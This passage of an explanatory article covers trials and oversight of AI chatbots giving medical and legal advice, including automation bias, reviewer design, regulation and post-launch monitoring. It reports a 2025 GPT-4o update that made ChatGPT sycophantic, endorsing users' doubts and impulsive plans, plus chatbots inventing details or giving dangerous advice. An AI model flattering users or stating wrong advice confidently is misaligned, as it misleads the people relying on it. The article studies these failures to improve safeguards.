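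The first column probably exaggerates the loss. An answer counted as right if it named any condition on the doctors' list, which favours long answers, and people named only 1.33 conditions on average. The gap is much smaller for the level of care, which has a single right answer. Llama 3 alone did not do significantly better on that measure than the people who used it.

Users often left out information that the models needed. The models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when they had the full scenario, but in only 66% to 73% of their conversations with people. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important facts, and in nine of those 16 the user never mentioned any further symptoms. One person with the gallstones scenario didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Others asked narrow questions,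 such as whether stress could be the cause.

Two people described a brain haemorrhage to GPT-4o in very similar words: a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Only the second had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, the classic sign of this kind of bleed, so the model had some reason to answer differently. Bean and colleagues treat the difference as inconsistency. Because those three symptoms can also mean meningitis, the model should still have treated the first message as urgent, or at least asked how the headache began.

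More information was lost between the models' replies and the users' final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were correct. Picking from the models' suggestions at random would have given about 34%, so users were barely able to tell correct suggestions from incorrect ones.

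Tests without human participants would not have revealed the problem. On exam questions about the same conditions, models sometimes scored above 80% where people using them scored below 20%. When the researchers replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, these simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people. Their scores did not predict which scenarios people would find difficult. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients chose the right level of care either every time or never. Simulated patients are still useful for finding faults early, but they can't replace a trial with people.

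Bean and colleagues conclude that people are better off with online searches or their own judgement, but this is true only of naming the condition. The chatbots made no detectable difference to how well participants judged the level of care needed, which matters more for safety. The participants were also not ill, and had to pick out symptoms from a page of text. Real patients don't have to do that, but they may be frightened or in pain.

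A team that runs its own trial should record three results for each case: whether the user supplied the decisive facts, whether the reply contained the right advice, and what the user decided to do. The team also needs a control group and many participants. An 80% chance of detecting a fall from 45% to 35% requires about 370 answers in each group. To support a claim about unusual cases, each group needs that many answers about unusual cases alone.

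### Can people tell sound advice from unsound?

Most regular users in the KFF poll felt confident that they could tell true health information from false, but judging by the 38.7% above, many of them seem to be mistaken. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a narrative review, describes another test, in which experts and non-experts judged 94 ChatGPT answers to incomplete descriptions of symptoms. The two groups agreed on only 34% of the answers, less often than two people tossing coins would, so the non-experts were using different standards from the experts.

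One such standard is how sure the chatbot sounds. When Bean and colleagues asked people to justify their choices, one replied that "the AI seemed pretty confident". People who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend language models for medical purposes, although they had done no better. A pleasant conversation can evidently raise trust without improving decisions, so a satisfaction survey is a poor test of safety.

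The form of the reply may matter as well. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* points out that web searches return fragmented and inconsistent information, while a chatbot combines it into one coherent answer fitted to the user's details. That answer is easier to understand, but the user no longer sees the disagreement between sources that would give them a reason to ask a doctor.

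A team can check whether users trust accurate answers more than inaccurate ones by copying the design of *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026). Five physicians and ten laypeople rated the same chatbot answers to 30 questions from a public medical forum. The physicians rated accuracy and potential harm, and the laypeople rated how trustworthy each answer was and how easy it was to act on. The team can then look for answers that laypeople trust but physicians consider harmful.

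A team can also test wording by writing a confident and a hedged version of each reply. Some of the replies should be wrong, because a test with only right replies would show the benefit of confident wording but not the harm. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 replies are right, and that confident wording raises the share of people who follow a right reply from 70% to 85% and the share who follow a wrong one from 50% to 80%. Then 135 more people follow good advice and 30 more follow bad advice. If following a wrong reply is ten times as bad as ignoring a right one, the confident wording does more harm than good.

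### Newer models and rarer diseases

Crooks and Liars (2026) reports that OpenAI responded to the Oxford trial by saying it has phased out the version tested and that current models are significantly better at health questions. Current models surely know more medicine, but GPT-4o already named a relevant condition 94.7% of the time when it had the facts. A newer model would have to handle the conversation better, for example by asking about missing symptoms and by putting the most dangerous possibility first instead of listing several.

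Some newer models may do this, but no one seems to have published a repeat of the trial with a model from 2026. Syfrah lists a planned trial comparing laypeople using DeepSeek with laypeople using a search engine. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) makes much the same complaint about medical tests as Lou and Shin make about legal benchmarks. It proposes scoring whether the model asks key questions first, corrects a patient's unsafe plan, handles uncertainty about urgency sensibly, and leaves a summary a clinician can use. These scores would be more relevant to the losses in the transcripts than another exam score.

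Bean and colleagues chose common conditions and warn that results might differ for rare ones. The results could be better or worse for the language model. People are less likely to know which facts matter in a rare disease, so they may leave out more of them. But a search engine is also less helpful when the user doesn't know what to search for.

A trial with medical students suggests that the benefit can be large. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 34 students with a language model made the right diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, against 32.4% for 34 students without one. In a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare disease that inflames blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with a model were right and none of the others were. The students had medical training and worked on prepared cases, so the trial avoided much of the loss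 that occurred in the Oxford trial. Its results are still a good reason not to assume that a model makes every user worse at recognising unusual diseases.

### Doctors who get wrong advice

Professionals can also benefit less from a model than its score when tested alone suggests. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* that giving physicians access to a language model did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning, although the model alone did much better than the physicians.

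A later trial in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, was more encouraging. All the doctors first took a course on using language models. Those given access to a model scored 71.4% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 42.6% for those with only conventional resources. Because everyone took the course, the trial can't show how much of the benefit came from the training. The model alone still scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it.

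If the model is usually better, doctors can raise their scores by agreeing with it more often, but this becomes dangerous when the model is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial that tested this in the summer of 2025, also in Pakistan. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI course worked through six written cases and could consult GPT-4o. One group got error-free suggestions. The researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the other group's suggestions.

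The physicians who got the flawed advice scored significantly lower. About 70% of participants consulted the model, so the average difference between the groups understates the effect on those who read the advice. Twenty hours of training did not remove automation bias, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether training reduced the bias.

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy for automation bias. They gave 72 trained physicians six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted serious errors in the advice for three of them. Half the physicians saw only the advice. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a coloured traffic light with an accuracy rating averaged from the scores of three models from different families. Physicians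 who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The result is evidence that displaying a confidence level can make doctors check more selectively, though the trial tested the two cues only together. The trial may also overstate how well the traffic light works. Researchers wrote the errors into the advice, so the three other models had no particular tendency to share them. When errors arise naturally, different models often make the same one, as in Demir's test of legal holdings. The light would then be green on a wrong answer, which could be worse than having no light.

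Errors were also far more frequent than they would be in a good product. A physician who sees a serious error in half the cases has good reason to become suspicious. Automation bias could be stronger in a clinic where the advice is nearly always sound.

### Law students with two kinds of tool

The best comparable trial in law, reported in *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026), measured the quality of finished work. It compared Vincent AI, a legal tool that uses retrieval, with o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, and with no AI. According to Michigan Law Quadrangle (2025), 127 students at two American law schools each completed six tasks, such as writing to a client or analysing a complaint. They did two tasks with each tool and two without AI.

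Both tools improved the quality of the work. They also raised productivity in five of the six tasks, with statistically significant gains of 50% to 130%. The reasoning model deepened the students' analysis, while Vincent AI did not increase the number of hallucinations. vLex, which sells Vincent AI, claims in *Ready for Primetime* (2025) that work done with the tool contained fewer hallucinations than the students' unaided work.

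The errors in this trial came from the tools themselves, so the trial resembles ordinary legal work more closely than one with planted errors. But it didn't measure how many errors the students caught and corrected, or how they would do when the search finds nothing relevant. Both tools date from 2024, and the participants were students. A firm that tests a current product should record how its lawyers use the time they save. If they spend it on more documents, they may check each one less.

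### The errors that survive a check

Checking is likely to work worst on unusual cases. The answer is as fluent as all the others, and reviewers who have seen hundreds of good answers and few bad ones expect this one to be right. They also may not know enough to recognise the mistake, for example when a family doctor reviews advice about a rare blood disease or a housing lawyer reviews a point of immigration law.

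Suppose that a reviewer checks 1,000 drafts and catches 90% of the errors in ordinary cases but 40% of those in unusual ones. The other numbers in the table are invented too:

| Cases | Drafts | Errors before review | Caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 900 | 40 | 36 | 4 |
| Unusual | 100 | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| All | 1,000 | 70 | 48 | 22 |

The review removes more than two thirds of the errors, but 18 of the 22 that remain are in unusual cases. An unusual case is about seven times as likely as an ordinary one to contain an error before the review, and about 40 times as likely after it. Someone who audits a random sample of 50 approved drafts would expect to find about one error and could easily find none.

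A better model can even leave more errors uncaught after review. Suppose a new version halves the errors in ordinary cases and changes nothing in unusual ones. Reviewers now see errors less often and relax, and the share they catch in unusual cases drops from 40% to 20%. After review, two errors remain in ordinary cases and 24 in unusual ones. The total of 26 is higher than before the upgrade. A team should test whether its reviewers relax this much, and repeat the test whenever it changes the model.

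### Ways to arrange the review

One common proposal is for professionals to commit to a view before seeing the model's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested this in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, with 70 American physicians and a specially prompted version of GPT-4. One group answered using conventional resources, then saw the model's analysis and could revise their answers. The other group saw the model's analysis first. In both groups, the model also produced a table of agreements and disagreements, with comments on each diagnosis.

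Physicians who answered first scored 75% before they saw the model's analysis and 82% afterwards. Those who saw the analysis first scored 85%. The difference between 82% and 85% was not significant, though the second group did better on the final diagnosis and next steps. Answering first therefore had no advantage in this trial, but the model alone scored 87%, so deferring to it usually helped. Answering first should help when the model is wrong, and testing that would require planting errors in the analysis shown to both groups.

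When physicians committed to an answer first, the trial could measure the model's effect on each decision. Scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the physician saw the model's analysis and fell in 12. The model probably also adopted physicians' ideas when they answered first. In a sample of 58 cases, its supposedly independent analysis included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the physician had answered first, against 3% when the model had. Software can keep the model's analysis independent by withholding the physician's answer until the model has produced its own.

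Another design makes the answer easier to check by showing its sources and listing the facts that are missing. Opening the sources helps a lawyer find a misrepresented case. The physician who gets the feverish traveller's summary would probably react to a line stating that nobody had asked about travel. The list of missing facts should come from a fixed checklist for the symptom, since a model that didn't ask about travel may also leave it off the list.

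The system can also route doubtful cases to a specialist. In the example above, a specialist who catches 80% of the errors in unusual cases would leave 6 errors instead of 18. If the system recognises only half of the unusual cases and the errors are evenly spread, 12 remain. ASHABot, a chatbot for community health workers in India, works roughly this way. It passes questions it can't answer to nurse-midwives, who vote on an answer that the system can then reuse (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025, *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*). This depends on a good threshold for doubt and misses any error the system makes confidently.

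Vedadi and colleagues built a version of AMIE for a fourth design, in which the system takes the history and a physician decides. The physician reviews the case later rather than watching the chat live as in the Boston clinic study. This guardrailed version, g-AMIE, interviews the patient but may not offer a diagnosis or recommend treatment. Before the patient sees each reply, a second program checks it for such advice and revises it if necessary. After the interview, g-AMIE writes a structured note and a draft message to the patient. The physician sees both beside the full transcript, can edit them, and either sends the message or arranges a follow-up.

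The researchers tested g-AMIE with actors in 60 scenarios and compared it with early-career physicians and with a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, all working under the same rules. By the strictest count, g-AMIE kept to the ban on individual advice in 90% of scenarios. Its questions covered 64.2% of the warning signs on the examiners' lists, compared with 40.0% for the physicians and 51.7% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. After review, its top diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of scenarios, compared with 53.3% and 63.3% for the same two groups. Reviewing a case took about 40% less of a physician's time than a full text consultation took in an earlier study.

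The physicians' review did little to improve g-AMIE's work. The overseeing physicians approved 93.3% of its messages, with or without edits. Independent physicians judged that the edits improved the diagnosis in only 4 of the 60 scenarios and made it worse in 13. They rated the overseer's final decision favourably in half the scenarios, and most often complained that the overseer had not made the right edits to the notes. The overseers reliably corrected details that g-AMIE had made up, so they were better at catching false statements than at improving its reasoning.

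Some of this may be due to how the experiment was set up. The overseers and the independent physicians sometimes had different ideas of what a note is for, and the clinicians in the comparison groups had no practice at taking a history without giving advice. g-AMIE's diagnoses were also usually right, which left little room to improve them. But a hospital can't count a physician's approval as a second opinion unless it has measured what the approval adds, especially when the system's first diagnosis is wrong.

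Under delayed review, no one watches the chat for emergencies as the live supervisor did in Boston. In interviews, the overseeing physicians said they wanted more flexible ways to contact patients and escalate their care. A patient who mentions chest pain at two in the morning can't wait for a physician to open the note at nine, so the system has to apply its emergency rules during the chat, even if it is otherwise forbidden to give advice.

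## Deciding on launch, meeting legal duties and monitoring

A system that makes mistakes may still be worth launching if its users would otherwise do worse. Without it, some may see a professional, some may use a search engine and others may get no help.

### What users would do without it

Suppose a legal-aid office is considering a chatbot for tenants who face eviction. Of 1,000 likely users, 700 would otherwise get no help, 200 would search the web and 100 would see an adviser. In these three groups, 40%, 30% and 10% would lose homes that the law entitled them to keep, or 350 people in all. The office's tests suggest that the chatbot would reduce the total to 250, but not in every case group:

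| Tenants | Lose their home without the chatbot | Lose their home with it |
|---|---|---|
| 900 ordinary | 315 | 190 |
| 100 unusual | 35 | 60 |
| All 1,000 | 350 | 250 |

The chatbot would save 125 homes in ordinary cases but lead to the loss of 25 more in unusual ones, perhaps because a confidently stated deadline stops a tenant from ringing the court. If the office could recognise the unusual cases and keep them away from the chatbot, the total number of homes lost would fall to 225, even if those tenants got no other help.

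The result also depends on who uses the chatbot. Among 1,000 tenants who could all have seen an adviser, only 100 would have lost their homes, so with the same chatbot another 150 would lose theirs. An office can start with a small pilot and ask each user what they would have done without the chatbot.

### The access argument

For many people with legal problems, the alternative to a language model is no help. The Legal Services Corporation funds civil legal aid in the United States. Its *Low-Income Americans Face Immense Justice Gap*, a summary of a 2022 report by the corporation, reports that low-income Americans got no help, or not enough, for 92% of the civil legal problems that substantially affected them. In 2021 they brought about 1.9 million problems to organisations that the corporation funds, and 1.4 million of those got too little help or none. Cost keeps others from asking for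 help. In the corporation's *The Justice Gap Report* (2022), 53% of low-income Americans doubted that they could find a lawyer they could afford.

Critics reply that people with no alternative are also the least likely to notice a wrong answer, as Lou and Shin argue about people without lawyers. Both points can be true of the same product, as in the table. But the 92% figure measures the need for help and doesn't show that a chatbot meets it. Most people can already search the web for free, and chatbot users in the Oxford trial did no better than people who mostly did that. So a team that relies on the access argument should compare its system with a search engine as well as with no help.

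Access can also improve if the tool goes to overworked professionals instead of the public. For *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, Cheong, Liu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 people who work in American public defence, where some Louisiana lawyers have had as many as 1,000 clients. The interviewees saw the most promise in sorting through large volumes of evidence, such as recordings, and the least in courtroom work and defence strategy. A lawyer can check a summary against the recording, a safeguard that a tenant acting alone doesn't have.

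### When health software is a medical device

In both the United States and the European Union, whether software is regulated as a medical device depends mainly on its intended purpose. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that its maker intends for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises health professionals, if they can review the basis of each recommendation and don't have to rely on the recommendation itself. Software that advises patients doesn't qualify. The exemption depends on professionals actually reviewing the advice, and the trials on automation bias give some reason to doubt that they do.

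A general chatbot can fall outside these rules even if millions of people ask it about symptoms, because its maker doesn't sell it for that purpose. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) describes three levels of oversight: software that is not a device, low-risk functions for which the agency chooses not to enforce its requirements, and devices that need its review before sale. By November 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, but none that use generative AI for mental health.

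That month the agency asked its advisory committee about a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression. According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), the committee thought waiting lists may not be ideal comparison groups. It wanted trials to include patients like those who would use the product and to account for missed cases. It was more comfortable with a chatbot treating mild symptoms than moderate or severe depression, and suggested that a fully autonomous product might have to perform as well as one with human involvement. This advice does not bind the FDA, and most of the published therapy trials would not meet it.

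Speakers at the meeting disagreed about products sold for "wellness". Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research argued that the distinction between wellness and treatment is flawed, because a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. A psychologist from Slingshot AI, which makes the chatbot Ash, argued that existing rules deal with the main risks of such products. Slingshot has an obvious interest in that view. Zuckerman's point is hard to dismiss, since users can write about anything, however the app is labelled.

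The EU's Medical Device Regulation classifies software by the harm a wrong decision could cause. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa or higher, and in class IIb or III if an error could cause serious harm or death. Graham and colleagues knew of only one language-model product approved to support diagnosis, a class IIb tool for clinicians called Dr Valmed. They also point out that legislators wrote the device rules without language models in mind.

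The EU's AI Act adds duties such as risk management and human oversight for high-risk systems. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that a change in July postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, including the triage of emergency patients, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety laws. In the original Act, those products included medical devices. The listed legal uses concern courts and similar bodies, so a chatbot that advises tenants would probably not count as high-risk.

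### State laws on therapy and companion chatbots

Covington's *FDA to Convene Advisory Committee Meeting on GenAI Mental Health Devices* (2025) notes growing attention to these products in the American states. Four early laws take different approaches:

| State | Law and start date | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Utah | HB 452, May 2025 | A mental health chatbot must disclose that it is AI, and its supplier may not sell users' identifiable health information |
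| Nevada | AB 406, July 2025 | A provider may not claim that its AI can deliver professional mental health care |
| Illinois | Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, August 2025 | AI may not conduct therapy, though licensed therapists may use it for supporting tasks |
| California | SB 243, January 2026 | The operator of a companion chatbot needs a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts |

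An app that is lawful in Utah with a clear notice may be unlawful in Illinois regardless of its notice. Illinois exempts self-help materials, but it isn't obvious whether that exemption covers a chatbot that replies to a user's account of their own marriage. A developer can't settle that question by calling the product a coach, and should get legal advice for each state before launch.

### Legal advice without a licence

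American states allow only licensed lawyers to practise law, with some exceptions. Anyone may publish general legal information, but applying the law to one person's facts usually counts as legal advice. This complicates the safeguards in the earlier tests, because a chatbot that asks how the eviction notice arrived and then works out the deadline is safer than one that recites the general rule, but it also looks more like it is practising law. England lets anyone give legal advice and reserves only certain tasks, such as conducting litigation, for authorised people.

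Regulators can also act against exaggerated claims. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, finalised an order against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The agency alleged that the company had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay had to pay $193,000 and stop making such claims without evidence. In March 2026 the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in Chicago, alleging among other things that ChatGPT had practised law without a licence. Courts have yet to give a general answer on whether a chatbot can practise law at all.

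### Who pays when the advice is wrong

Legal responsibility is clearest when a professional uses the system. Lawyers are responsible for what they file, and courts have sanctioned some for citing invented cases. Clinicians are responsible for the care they give, but it is less clear whether they could be negligent for ignoring a correct warning from the software. That question will matter more as the warnings improve.

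An organisation that puts a chatbot on its website should expect to be held responsible for what the chatbot tells people. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The ruling doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but a clinic or advice service would be unwise to count on a better result.

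The developer's liability is the least settled. An injured user can argue that a chatbot's design was defective if the chatbot is a product, but the claim is harder if its output is closer to speech or a service. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product claims against Character.AI go forward, but the companies have agreed to settle, so no appeal court will resolve the question in that case. The lawsuits over suicides may eventually resolve it. In the EU, a new Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software as a product, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law.

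Regulatory approval could make it harder for injured patients to win compensation. At the FDA meeting, Michael Abrams of the campaign group Public Citizen warned that companies might use the agency's authorisation of an autonomous device to avoid liability. The US Supreme Court set a precedent in 2008, when it ruled that the FDA's strictest form of review blocks many injury claims under state law. With so much unsettled, a clinic's contract with the vendor should state who investigates an error, who tells the patient and who pays.

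### What happened in Nairobi

Penda Health, a network of 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has some of the best evidence from live use. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship, treat most of its patients. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to read clinicians' notes as they type. A green tick means no concern, a yellow bell means there is advice to read, and a red pop-up marks a serious problem that the clinician has to acknowledge before going on.

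*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the AI Consult tool. Physicians who read a sample of the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. They saw only the notes, so some of the improvement may be in record-keeping rather than care. OpenAI paid for the study and helped to analyse it. When Penda telephoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group were not feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

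Soon afterwards, an independent group led a randomised trial, with some Penda staff as co-authors, that followed patients for 14 days (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients whose clinicians had the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 patients whose clinicians did not (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate favoured the tool, but the data were compatible with a range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Expert reviewers again rated the notes from clinicians with the tool as better. A buyer who had seen only the first study would probably have expected a larger benefit to patients.

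Reviewers attributed no serious harm in the trial to the tool, but the trial was far too small to rule out rare harms or benefits. Detecting modest differences in deaths or hospital admissions might have required more than 100,000 patients. Michigan Public (2026) reports that one clinician credits AI Consult with catching a condition in a child who "would have just gone home". A few such cases would matter enormously to the families but barely change the average outcome.

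The results also depend on how clinicians respond to the warnings. In the first study, the tool's warnings had little effect until Penda added coaching, feedback and technical fixes. The share of visits that ended with a red warning unresolved then fell from 35–40% to 20%. The trial added no such incentives, and in a sample of 1,000 red warnings, clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5%. The expert panel rated 42 of the 1,000 pieces of advice as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, so clinicians should not have followed all of it.

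Penda's quality team reviewed 100 randomly chosen cases from the first version of AI Consult and found no unsafe advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026) reports that a panel of physicians later reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of them (7.8%). If the true rate was 7.8%, the chance of finding none in 100 cases was about 3 in 10,000, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference. The two sets of reviewers probably applied different standards, though the tool or its use may also have changed. A team shouldn't rely on its own staff alone to decide what counts as harm.

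The same panel found that the advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases, so agreement with guidelines didn't guarantee safety. Of the 115 harmful recommendations, 67 appeared in the clinician's final notes.

### Logging, sampling and following up

Penda could do these checks because it kept the model's input, its output and the final notes. An operator needs the same records for each conversation, plus the versions of the model and prompt, to tell which change caused a new failure. Before launch, the operator can run the system in what Penda calls shadow mode, where the software records its advice without showing it to anyone, so that reviewers can later compare the advice with what the professional did.

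These logs contain very private information, and users should know that reviewers may read them. The operator should remove names, limit who has access and delete the logs after a set time. Asking people to leave out identifying details is not enough. Penda trains its clinicians to do this, and its data team still found possible identifying details in about 5 of every 10,000 notes. Members of the public will include far more. Legal logs carry a further risk. Cheong and colleagues warn that lawyer-client confidentiality may not cover records held by an AI company. A court could then order their disclosure, perhaps to the other side in the dispute.

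Nobody can read every conversation in a large service, so the operator has to choose a sample. Suppose a symptom checker handles 10,000 conversations a week, including 100 with people who have an emergency with atypical signs. The current version gives one of those 100 dangerous advice. An update raises the number to ten. Reviewers can read 100 conversations a week, and software can flag 500 that look unusual, which include eight of the ten failures. The time it takes to notice the problem depends on which 100 the reviewers read:

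| What reviewers read each week | Failures found per week, on average | Weeks until a 95% chance of finding one | People given dangerous advice by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 at random | 0.1 | 30 | 300 |
| 50 flagged and 50 at random | 0.81 | 3.7 | 37 |
| 100 flagged | 1.6 | 1.9 | 19 |

With random sampling, reviewers could take more than half a year to notice the rise. The table also assumes that reviewers recognise every failure they read, and the waits double if they miss half. Reading only flagged conversations is quickest here, but some random reading is worth the delay because reviewers would otherwise never see the kinds of failure that the software doesn't flag.

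The operator can choose which conversations to flag by how much harm an error would do. For legal services, Taranukhin and Shwartz single out unsupported statements about deadlines, eligibility, child custody, detention and immigration. The operator could start with conversations on those subjects, and with those in which the user contradicted an earlier fact or the system answered after failing to find a source.

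The operator also has to contact some users to find out how their cases ended. Those who don't answer may include the people with the worst outcomes, such as patients in intensive care. About 60% of patients in Penda's first study didn't respond to the eight-day call. An operator should report the share of people it couldn't reach and, where possible, check hospital or court records for a sample of them.

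### After every update

A fixed test can catch the same problem much sooner than live sampling. If the team keeps 500 cases of atypical emergencies and runs them after the update in the example, it would see about 50 failures instead of about 5 that same day. The team should rerun the test whenever the model, prompt or search system changes, and keep the cases private so that developers don't tune the system to them. For legal advice, the team also has to update the answer key, because a rule change can make a correct deadline wrong.

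The test can only catch the faults it covers. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT so agreeable that it endorsed users' doubts and impulsive plans. The company began withdrawing the update within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it explained that its standard tests had looked good and that users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. OpenAI had no specific launch test for sycophancy, and it released the update even though some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

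One likely cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The supportive reply about the birthday party would have done well on such ratings too. A therapy service should therefore test whether the model agrees with users' false beliefs, separately from measuring user satisfaction, and give experienced testers the power to delay a release. A clinic or firm that builds on another company's model should ask for a version that won't change until the clinic or firm has rerun its own tests.

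### Deciding in advance when to stop

A team with a popular product will find reasons to wait for more data after a bad week, so a stopping rule should specify the failure, the number that triggers a pause and the person who can order it. In the symptom-checker example, the rule might be to pause after two confirmed cases of dangerous advice in any four-week review period, with half of the conversations that reviewers read coming from those flagged. If the failures are independent, this rule has about an 83% chance of stopping the bad update in the first four weeks. It would also stop the old version by mistake in about 4% of four-week periods, or roughly once every two years.

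Lowering the trigger to one case would catch the bad update about 96% of the time, but would also stop the old version in 28% of periods. The better rule depends on how much harm a pause does. If the operator can return to the previous version within an hour, a false alarm does little harm and the stricter rule makes sense. If a pause means closing the service, some users will lose the only help they have. The plan should say where those users can go instead, and staff should test it before launch by calling the numbers in the closing message.
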